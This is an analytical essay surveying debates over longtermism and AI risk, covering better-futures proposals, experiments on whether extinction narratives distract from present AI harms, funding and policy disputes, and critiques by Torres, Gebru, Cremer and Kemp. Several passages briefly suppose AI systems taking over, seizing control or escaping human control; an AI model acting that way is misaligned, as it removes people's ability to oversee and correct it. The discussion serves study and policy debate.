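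Work on concentrated power would try to prevent AI-backed coups and stop any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest that major international treaties should expire unless governments renew them, so that an early mistake doesn't become permanent.

Digital minds may need legal protection if they turn out to be conscious. Since a future economy could contain far more of them than humans, the first laws about them could affect most of the lives that ever exist. Researchers don't yet know which systems would be conscious, so temporary laws may again be better than permanent ones.

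MacAskill and Assadi propose a temporary ban on claiming territory or resources beyond Earth. Rules about asteroid mining could come sooner and set a precedent. A reader of the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* called space governance intractable because a country with a decisive advantage could ignore any treaty. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should rely on treaties to hold. He still thought research on space governance was worthwhile, because automated factories might let humanity expand into space within decades, but he didn't think it should be the next big cause.

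Some of these projects do not need the far future to justify them. Moorhouse said that longtermism rarely decides what Forethought works on, since most of its topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes. This is clearly true of coups and of the character of AI systems that people use every day, but much less true of the ownership of distant stars, which would almost entirely benefit people born much later.

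### Whose idea of better?

People who disagree about almost everything else can agree to prevent extinction, but they have very different ideas of a great future. One contributor to the *Discussion Thread* was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond ensuring that it exists, because visions that would have seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad now. Another worried that much of the work is a contest over shares, where utilitarians securing 5% more of the universe for their aims leaves 5% less for everyone else. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists who took part in the symposium, said that attempts to change humanity's long-run direction are roughly "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values. He called this view cynical and oversimplified but more or less held it.

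MacAskill agrees that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful thought. This proposal answers much of the objection to work that keeps options open, such as preventing coups or making treaties temporary. It helps less with choosing the values of an AI system that may advise billions of people, because any choice will favour some moral views over others, and so would leaving the choice to AI companies' commercial interests.

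A reader of *Better Futures* questioned its picture of the best future as an island, since MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect that humanity will probably miss it. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship that people should keep improving, whether or not it ever reaches the island. In practice this may lead to much the same work as viatopia, but it is a useful check on projects that would be worthwhile only if humanity came close to perfection.

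The model also assumes that F is positive. If the average surviving future contained more bad than good, raising S would make things worse. Several contributors to the thread doubted that the good would outweigh the bad. In his draft estimate, MacAskill gives suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. Though he says he is far from certain, he still expects work on great futures to do more good than work against terrible ones, partly because he thinks future people will miss opportunities for good more often than they create something terrible.

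### The 2025 debate

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. Members debated whether one more talented person or donor would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. They voted by placing their picture on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement (Tremlett, 2025, *Announcing*). The wrap-up post, *Best of*, showed the final vote as an image and gave no totals in the text.

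Totals would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including digital minds, and one voter ignored it. Under this definition, if AI systems killed every human and carried on without us, that would not count as extinction. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90%, because he didn't think the AI systems that replaced us would count as life or matter morally.

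The footnote also meant that most AI alignment work counted as making a surviving future better, whereas in MacAskill and Trammell's model, preventing a worthless AI takeover raises S. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had worked on the theory of comparing causes, therefore voted against the statement even though he thought AI risk deserved the most attention. To see how much the classification can matter, suppose that all of the 20% risk in the earlier example comes from AI takeover. If the AI civilisation would be worthless, preventing the takeover adds 0.02, as before. If it would be half as good as ours, the future is already worth 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, and preventing the takeover adds only 0.01. So part of the disagreement over whether to prioritise survival or better futures is about how good AI successors would be.

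Among people who explained their votes, those who favoured preventing extinction mostly thought that other attempts to shape the future wouldn't work. One asked for examples of projects from 20 years earlier that had aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. Those who favoured improving the future often said that few people were working on its quality, or that a long future full of suffering would be worse than none.

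Since then, longtermists have shifted their attention towards risks that would leave humanity alive. Hutchinson gives several reasons. AI systems understand what people want better than many researchers expected ten years ago. AI has also improved slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it to gain power, but perhaps too quickly for governments to respond. She thinks American institutions are in worse shape than people expected. She also suspects the change is partly fashion, since concern about concentrated power is easier to share with people who don't think about the far future.

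MacAskill replied by citing a survey from a February 2026 meeting on existential security. Its 16 respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first among nine causes, ahead of power-seeking AI, and space governance last. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He estimated that effective altruists and AI safety people still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into concentration of power, even after adjusting for quality. If that is right, moving some people from AI safety to concentration of power is a modest correction and doesn't require anyone to abandon survival as a goal.

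### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney's minimal longtermism asks only for more work on a few technological risks. They contrast it with *expansive* longtermism, which makes three larger claims:

1. Many different kinds of action can greatly improve the far future.
2. The far future determines which option is best in nearly every decision that anyone makes.
3. Both claims will probably remain true for decades, even if the world spends more than half its income on the far future.

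Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. MacAskill's argument depends only on the first, and only for a few areas of work. Greaves and Tarsney take no firm position on expansive longtermism, but they find the arguments for it much more speculative.

Their examples show how uneven the evidence is for the first claim. Faster economic growth may only bring people sooner to a level of wealth beyond which they gain little. Settling space earlier could have a more lasting benefit, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. They also see promise in investing money for future philanthropists. They are much less sure about changing values and institutions, where any estimate relies heavily on personal judgement. They suggest that in such cases it may be wise to start by strongly presuming that our choices barely affect the distant future,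 and to adjust that view only a little in response to weak evidence. MacAskill's account of lock-in describes the mechanism that they found missing, but his probabilities are still personal judgements. On this approach, the ratio of 36 should count for much less than it seems to.

Greaves and Tarsney note that if only work on technological risks reliably helps the far future, people would learn more from hearing about those risks than about longtermism. This is close to what Alexander and Nanda recommended. A longtermist who accepts *Better Futures* has more reason to keep the word "longtermism", because "existential risk" leaves out many of the improvements MacAskill wants.

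The second claim is harder to believe. Greaves and Tarsney consider the argument that a nutritious breakfast makes people work better, which slightly raises economic growth, which affects the far future for better or worse. Such faint effects can outweigh nearer ones only if the stakes are astronomical. If work on existential risk is only 10 or 100 times as good as the best ordinary charity, the nearer effects of most daily choices may well matter more. With a 1% chance of lasting safety, AI safety work came out about forty times as cost-effective as malaria nets. That would be a good reason for a donor to switch charities, but a very poor reason to base everyday choices on their far-future effects.

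## Does worry about future catastrophe neglect people harmed by AI now?

AI systems already harm people. Software discriminates against some job applicants and patients, fraudsters use AI to make convincing fakes, and police forces track people with face recognition. Critics who work on these problems often object to talk of extinction, but for different reasons. Some say that frightening predictions distract the public from harms happening now. Others say that money and legislation go to imaginary dangers instead of real ones. Philosophers have added the moral objection that it is wrong to put people who may never exist ahead of people who need help today.

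Only the moral accusation has much to do with longtermism. Someone who fears AI purely because it might kill everyone alive can still distract the public or use up a legislator's time. Talking only about the danger to "you and everyone you know", as Alexander suggested, would therefore not satisfy most of these critics.

### Five alarming headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether the public gets distracted. The experiments took place in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't later choose the ones that fitted the results. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about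 immediate dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If alarming predictions distract people, those who had just read about extinction should have given present harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

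| What people rated | February: 3,000 Americans | May: 3,000 Americans and Britons | June: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

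Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. In February, reading about extinction also made them think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. In June, when participants rated all the harms, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

The May result that favours the critics is a 0.42-point fall in the expected impact of immediate harms. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June found no such fall. Calculations from the published figures suggest that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

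The experiments also let participants give every danger nine out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank dangers and offered some a petition to sign, but their published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. They also measured opinions immediately after people read five headlines, and years of news coverage may affect opinions very differently. Their participants were members of the public, but critics worry at least as much about distracting editors, donors and ministers.

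Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. This more careful wording fits the evidence better than the flat denial in the article's title.

### Where the money and the laws went

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how companies and governments use automated decisions, is more concerned with resources than with public opinion. Its position paper, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accepts that AI poses long-term risks but argues that concern about hypothetical superintelligence gets far too much money and influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety. In July 2025 the British government announced an international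 coalition to fund research on alignment. When Müller and Spielkamp looked at job advertisements in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on more speculative dangers. They also report that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

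This is good evidence that people who worry about catastrophe have money and access, but not that people who work on present harms have lost either. To show a loss, we would need to know what the donors would otherwise have funded. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, so it might well have bought more malaria nets. In that case, the people who lost out were children in poor countries, whom hardly anyone mentions in arguments about distraction.

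Some groups that work on AI's present harms have received more money since the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on AI's present effects, though they set no timetable. But the release of ChatGPT had raised interest in everything to do with AI, and these groups might have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

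The record on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered dangerous models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted a few days later, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers explained that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms, which justifies the summit's focus only if those bodies act.

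All these decisions date from 2023, when the dispute was new. A slow change in donors' or governments' priorities would have taken longer to appear.

Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. The suspicion is reasonable for voluntary research programmes, which cost a company little and improve its reputation. It is less convincing for laws that could immediately cost a company money by stopping it from releasing its product. Some critics go further and call longtermism an ideology of the powerful, but money could be going to the wrong problems even if everyone's motives were good.

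They also complain that people discuss superintelligence as if it were bound to arrive, when societies could decide not to build it. Company executives who announce that they know how to build it deserve this criticism, but people who campaign for a pause or a ban don't, because they are trying to get societies to make that decision.

### How unlikely does a disaster have to be?

A month after leading scientists and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, *Nature* published the editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks", and suggested that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation.

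Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accuses the editors of forgetting a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they treat many people with chest pain as possible heart patients, because a missed heart attack does far more harm than a false alarm. Criminal courts instead try hardest to avoid the false alarm, which for them is convicting an innocent person.

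His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them after pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about 1 in 100.

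Price suggests that the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill eight billion people should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts very roughly at 1 in 10 million. LeCun's estimate of the danger from AI, under 0.01%, is among the lowest from any well-known researcher, but a risk just below 0.01% would still be about a thousand times Price's limit.

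Müller and Spielkamp would object, as Shendruk did to Hubinger's figure, that such probabilities are personal judgements with no data behind them. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who manage risks often have to rely on expert opinion. He admits that those engineers had the advantage of having designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence.

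Price is right that the editors had no basis for dismissing the danger. But the rule covers only when to take a danger seriously, not how much to spend on it compared with other things. A hospital can examine every patient with chest pain without giving its whole budget to cardiology. Price also wants the same community of researchers and regulators to deal with both kinds of risk. His argument doesn't rely on future generations, because eight billion deaths are enough to justify a very low bar for taking the danger seriously.

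Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger is real. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone this century, calling the subject a distraction makes little sense, but if the chance is one in a billion, the critics are right. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

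Better evidence on those questions would probably do more to settle the argument than accusations about motives. But the podcast's guests are mostly technologists and scientists, and people who have lost a job or a benefit because of faulty software might disagree with them about values as well. Values played a larger part in the guests' discussion of AI companions, where some denied that comfort from a machine was the kind of good that matters.

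### The worst off

The moral charge of neglect doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, starts from Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on malaria nets and a trillion if spent on AI safety, assuming the future would hold 10²⁴ people. If donors and governments keep making this comparison, they will favor the future every time. No single decision takes anything away from the poor, but after enough such decisions the rich world might have abandoned the poorest countries.

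Hupfer compares this to a law that doesn't mention a minority but gradually moves resources to its better-off neighbours. After ten years the minority is much poorer, and it seems fair to say the law harmed it. Longtermists usually say their projects must not cause serious harm in the near term. She replies that this promise is either too strong or too weak. If they may never cause such harm, they can't keep putting the future first. If they may cause it when enough is at stake, tens of trillions of possible lives will always be enough, so the promise protects nobody.

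Greaves and MacAskill answered a similar objection in an early draft of their paper. Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off, and the worst-off people seem to be those in extreme poverty today. Greaves and MacAskill replied that some future people could be even worse off, for example under a repressive world government or a misaligned superintelligence. They also argued that the far future is so large that benefits to people in poverty today would need an extraordinary amount of extra weight to come first.

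The draft's own figures show how much. It supposes that $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and that 10¹⁵ people are still to come:

- $10,000 for AI safety: 10¹⁵ × 1 in 10 billion = 100,000 lives
- $10,000 for malaria nets at $3,500 a life: about 2.9 lives

The life of someone in extreme poverty would have to count about 35,000 times as much as a future life for malaria nets to be a better use of money than AI safety work. Few people would give it that much weight. But the required weight falls quickly on more cautious assumptions about the future. With a 1% chance of lasting safety after this century, AI safety work would be about forty times as cost-effective as nets, so a weight of just over forty would be enough. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, AI safety work would be only twice as cost-effective, and many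 people would give a child in extreme poverty more than double weight.

The reply that future people may be worse off supports efforts to prevent terrible futures, but it gives little support to efforts to prevent extinction, since someone who is never born isn't badly off.

Another reply, which Hupfer doesn't discuss in her summary of the argument, is that the future wouldn't take priority indefinitely, because each extra billion spent on safety would buy less of it. Greaves and Tarsney thought 2% of the world's income might be enough for the main technological risks. Most of the other 98% would still be available, and a small part of it could do an enormous amount for the poor.

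This makes complete neglect unlikely in practice, but it doesn't guarantee help for the poor, who would get it only once improving the future had become expensive. To guarantee it, a society could reserve a fixed share of its spending for people in extreme poverty. Someone who thinks future generations are one key priority among several can easily accept such a rule, but a strong longtermist could accept it only if it happened to be good for the far future.

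The conflict remains even if we count only people alive today. At a 10% risk, Lifland's figures imply that $4,500 saves twelve present lives through AI safety and one through malaria nets. But only about one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, so if the catastrophe would kill everyone, roughly one of those twelve would be very poor. Someone who cared only about the very poorest would therefore see little difference between the two at a 10% risk, and would choose the nets at 5%.

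Curran's example of the ten dying patients raises the same problem, because the 100 million people AI endangers in it could all be alive now. She allows that her argument may be weaker when a danger is large and the people it threatens would be badly off, since even a small improvement in their prospects might then deserve extra weight. Even so, if a catastrophe is likely enough, the present-people case can also imply that people in need should come second.

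The comparison with malaria nets leaves out people harmed by AI, who aren't mainly asking for charity. If a company's software rejects qualified applicants because of their race, the company owes them a remedy, even if the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Müller and Spielkamp similarly object that expected-value calculations leave out rights, which on some views nobody may violate for the sake of a greater benefit. Longtermists can accept this too, as long as they don't treat the compensation owed to a wronged person as money they can redirect to the best available cause.

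### Can present harms lead to catastrophe?

Some writers try to settle the dispute by arguing that the two concerns support each other. For example, Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Whether this is true depends largely on which problem is being fixed.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe the possible connections in most detail. They take from Ord the idea of a risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity's potential by itself but makes it more likely that something else will. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead desperate governments to develop or use terrible weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI can work in a similar way:

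- Competition between countries over AI could tempt them to skip safety precautions, and could also make nuclear war more likely.
- Algorithms that promote false or enraging stories could stop people from cooperating during a pandemic, as false claims about vaccines did during COVID-19.
- Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently.

None of these routes requires an AI system as clever as a person. But the paper presents its argument as a hypothesis and doesn't estimate how much any of these factors adds to the risk. Suppose the total existential risk this century is 10%, and distrust caused by AI makes every danger a twentieth more likely than it would otherwise be. Removing that distrust would cut the risk by about half a percentage point, hundreds of times what Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of AI safety work would achieve. Nobody has measured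 this effect, though, or knows how to remove distrust from a whole society.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks a catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms that weaken society until one more shock brings it down. It could also come from a decisive event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, which is what most discussions of existential risk describe. In her imagined world of 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and few people trust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

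An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast trouble can spread, but the world recovered from it. Her account needs a reason why people could never rebuild, even after several centuries. Without one, it describes a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A weaker version of her view, which she allows for, concerns only catastrophic risk and is much easier to believe.

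Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict where they would lead. She answers that the real world is this complex, and that governments should build systems to watch for early signs of trouble, as financial regulators do for banking crises. The plan is sensible, but until such systems exist there is little evidence that present harms are adding up in the way she fears.

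The connection is also much stronger for some harms than for others. Mass surveillance could lead to a permanent dictatorship in a few steps, while it would take a great many to get from a biased mortgage program to the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh agrees that not every social risk has existential implications. Campaigners may regret accepting the argument too eagerly. If present harms matter because they might contribute to a catastrophe, those that won't contribute get the lowest priority, even though a family that wrongly loses its home suffers just as much either way.

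Attention to present harms can also distract from future dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention writers who worried that governments were neglecting climate change and nuclear weapons because they were so focused on COVID-19. A government that spent all its time on this year's AI scandals could similarly neglect future risks from AI.

### A law that helps both

Limits on AI surveillance are probably the best example of a policy that protects people now and reduces existential risk. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found governments using AI surveillance in every major region, in advanced democracies as well as closed autocracies. Private companies are often involved. By 2022 Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments, and its employees had advised officers on how to persuade reluctant residents to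 share their recordings.

A law could require the police to get a court's permission before they use AI to identify or follow anyone. It would also cover recordings they get from private companies, so they couldn't avoid the rule by letting a company do the watching. Independent inspectors would publish how often the systems identify the wrong person, and every permission would expire after a few months.

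People alive today would benefit at once. The police would arrest fewer people on the basis of false matches, and journalists could meet their sources with less fear. People tend to censor themselves if they merely think someone may be watching, so many who never appear on camera would gain some freedom too.

The longer-term benefit is that seizing power becomes harder. Someone who wants to turn a democracy into a dictatorship has to find opponents before those opponents can organise. A new ruler can use a national face-recognition network on the first day if the state already has one, but otherwise has to build it, which takes time and gives judges, officials and voters a chance to resist. Suppose, for illustration, that a permanent AI-backed dictatorship has a 2% chance of arising this century, and that laws like this one reduce that chance by a twentieth. That is a cut of 0.1 percentage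 points, the same as Shulman and Thornley assumed for their $400 billion package, though for a different kind of catastrophe.

The law would have drawbacks. The same cameras might help the police find somebody preparing a biological attack, so courts would need to grant permission quickly in an emergency. The law would also do nothing about governments that are already authoritarian. Still, a person could support it without any view about superintelligence or the value of future generations.

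### Fifty inspectors or fifty testers

Many decisions require a tradeoff between reducing current harms and preventing a future catastrophe. Suppose a regulator has $10 million left in its budget, enough to hire fifty people. They could inspect the software that decides who receives welfare payments, and stop it from wrongly cutting off 20,000 families. Or they could test the most advanced AI models for signs that the models might help someone build biological weapons or might escape human control. The two jobs require different skills, so the regulator has to choose.

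Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction from AI by one in 100,000. At that rate, the testers' $10 million would cut it by one in 10 million. The table shows what that cut is worth if the guess is right, and if the true effect is a thousand times smaller.

| | Present lives saved | Future lives saved, if 10¹⁴ are to come |
|---|---|---|
| The guess is right | 800 | 10 million |
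| The guess is a thousand times too hopeful | 0.8 | 10,000 |

A regulator who counts only people alive today needs to know which row is closer to the truth. Eight hundred lives are probably worth more than 20,000 families' welfare payments, but less than one life is certainly not worth more. This regulator should hire the inspectors unless there is decent evidence that the tests work. A regulator who also counts future people would choose the testers in both rows, and would have much less reason to ask for that evidence. Müller and Spielkamp fear this when they write that one way of thinking "is designed to override the other".

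The regulator could avoid part of the problem by making the companies that sell welfare software pay for its inspection. They profit from the product and ought to bear the cost of its mistakes, and the $10 million could then go to the testers. But a fee would require a new law, and legislators with time for only one AI bill this year would still have to choose between that law and a bill on advanced models.

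## Who may decide on behalf of future generations?

Regulators answer to legislators, who answer to voters. People who will be born in 2300 can't vote, complain or sue, so anyone who claims to act for them is self-appointed. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, the political scientist David Karpf returns to the example of broken glass on a hiking trail. The hiker who dropped the glass is to blame if a child steps on it at once. But if it lies there for a century, thousands of other people could have cleared it up, and the question becomes how a society should organise the work. Longtermist philosophers have mostly asked what a good person should do about the future, while their political critics ask who would gain power if governments adopted longtermist views.

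### Could astronomical stakes excuse atrocities?

The philosopher Émile Torres once wrote a book defending longtermism. Torres, in *Against longtermism*, now calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world". Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), also by Torres, contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The future could hold so many good lives that a tiny cut in existential risk is worth more than millions of people alive today.
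2. We ought to do whatever has the best expected results.
3. Political leaders could come to believe both of these claims.
4. They might then sacrifice huge numbers of living people for a tiny cut in risk.

Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the second button also saves a million lives in expectation, so Torres says they would have to toss a coin.

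Most people would find that shocking, but neither button kills anyone. To conclude from the buttons that longtermism could justify an atrocity, Torres needs the second premise, which many longtermists reject. Greaves and MacAskill think prohibitions on killing may be close to absolute. Torres knows that some longtermists accept such limits, but replies that Bostrom has kept pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but thinks that newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's, avoid them.

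Moral limits are a good defense of the philosophers, but they are less reassuring about a politician, who could use the same arithmetic and leave out the limits. Hupfer's objection to promises that give way once enough is at stake also applies here.

Limits on killing also don't address another of Torres's examples. In 2013 Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Acting on this view need not violate anyone's rights. A longtermist can answer that lives are much cheaper to save in poor countries, but that only defends sending the money there, not ranking the lives this way.

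Some longtermists appeal to moral uncertainty instead. They aren't sure that the total view is right, so they also give weight to rights and to the special claims of people alive now. Whether this protects anyone depends on how they combine the theories. Suppose someone gives the total view a 10% chance of being true, and a 90% chance to the view that only present people count. They can save a million living people or fund a project that would save a billion future lives in expectation. If they multiply each theory's result by its probability, the project scores 100 million and saving the living scores 1 million, so they fund the project even though they think the theory behind it is probably false. Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this objection in general terms in *Democratising Risk*. Someone could avoid this result by giving each theory a share of the budget in proportion to its probability,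 so that 90% of the money went to the living however large the future might be.

The simplest reply is to hold only the weaker form of longtermism. Torres thinks we should care about people equally, no matter when they live, and make sacrifices for those who come later, which is close to saying that protecting future generations is a key moral priority. Müller and Spielkamp also accept that future people matter, but object to the calculations that longtermists build on this. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds that longtermists don't have to believe in total utilitarianism, settling space, or transhumanism, the hope that technology will take people beyond human biology. But the weaker view escapes Torres's argument only because it doesn't claim that the future outweighs everything else. Someone who adopts it can't then use the 10¹⁴ future lives to argue that AI safety should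 take priority over malaria nets.

### The people behind the race

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru joined Torres in 2024 to criticise a wider movement. They trace the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI. In *TESCREAL*, Torres describes the movement as enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a system for safety unless they know what it is for. Gebru and Torres conclude that the people building AGI use words like "safety" to evade accountability, and that researchers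 should build systems for defined tasks instead.

The first two premises are about people, so even if both are true, they don't show that longtermism is false. An idea can have ugly origins and still be correct, though such origins do give us a reason to check whose interests it leaves out. The claim about what caused the race is also hard to prove, because profit and rivalry between countries would give companies reasons to build AGI without any philosophy.

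The premise about testing is stronger, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody could test a system on most of the work in an economy. Developers can test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but a system that passes could still be dangerous in a way nobody thought to check. Many people who fear extinction would agree, and some campaign to stop AGI for this reason.

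Concern for the far future usually favours launching AI later than concern for people alive today does. An executive who cites the far future as a reason to build quickly is therefore ignoring what longtermism usually implies.

Karpf complains that billionaires use longtermism as intellectual cover. If the next million years are what matter, it hardly matters whether Tesla mistreats its factory workers, and a rich man who builds rockets can think of himself as humanity's benefactor. This is a good reason to be suspicious when the very rich pay for a philosophy that flatters them. But Karpf is criticizing how they use longtermism, and his criticism doesn't apply to the many supporters of AI safety, such as Nanda, who aren't longtermists.

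### Who defines the danger?

Cremer and Kemp first published their paper in 2021, when they worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that had done most to establish the study of existential risk. They criticise the field from inside, and their argument is the most careful of the three:

1. Nobody can say what counts as an existential catastrophe without saying which futures are worth having.
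2. A small group of people with unusual values has supplied the leading definitions.
3. The remedies they propose could expose everyone to new dangers.
4. People who will bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it.
5. So the public should help to decide which risks matter and what to do about them.

To support the first premise, Cremer and Kemp imagine that humanity lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, this would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war, though most people would probably call it a success. Ord hopes to avoid such disputes by first making humanity safe and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't tell whether humanity's potential is safe until we know what that potential is.

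To support the second premise, Cremer and Kemp point out that most people in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and that much of the field's money comes from a few very rich donors. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this makes the group wrong, but they argue that relying on one unusual theory is itself a risk when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

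Their main example of a dangerous remedy is Bostrom's proposal for a world where new technology might let a few people destroy civilisation. Everyone could have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials would watch for suspicious behaviour and send police or drones to stop it, a system that would be nearly ideal for an aspiring dictator.

The argument is strongest for catastrophes that humanity would survive, because people disagree about which futures would be terrible. It is much weaker for extinction, which almost everyone wants to avoid. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction separately from the ethics of the long-term future. They also want citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, to approve major proposals.

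But although such assemblies would make decisions about AI more democratic, they would not make them any fairer to future generations, because every member would be alive today. Members could decide that a cure for ageing was worth a 5% risk of extinction, and nobody from 2300 would be there to object.

### A policy that voters would keep

Shulman and Thornley start from the same concern about consent and reach a practical compromise. They define a strong longtermist policy as one that treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. A government that believed this would accept enormous costs for very small cuts in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from the world, ready to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions,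 medical care and parks to pay for this. Most citizens care only moderately about whether future generations exist, so they would vote the government out.

Cost-benefit analysis doesn't have this problem, because people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, it justifies spending far more than the United States does now. They also claim a policy based on it would reduce existential risk almost as much as the strong policy would. Most of the best projects for the far future, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, also save the lives of people alive today cheaply enough to pass a cost-benefit test.

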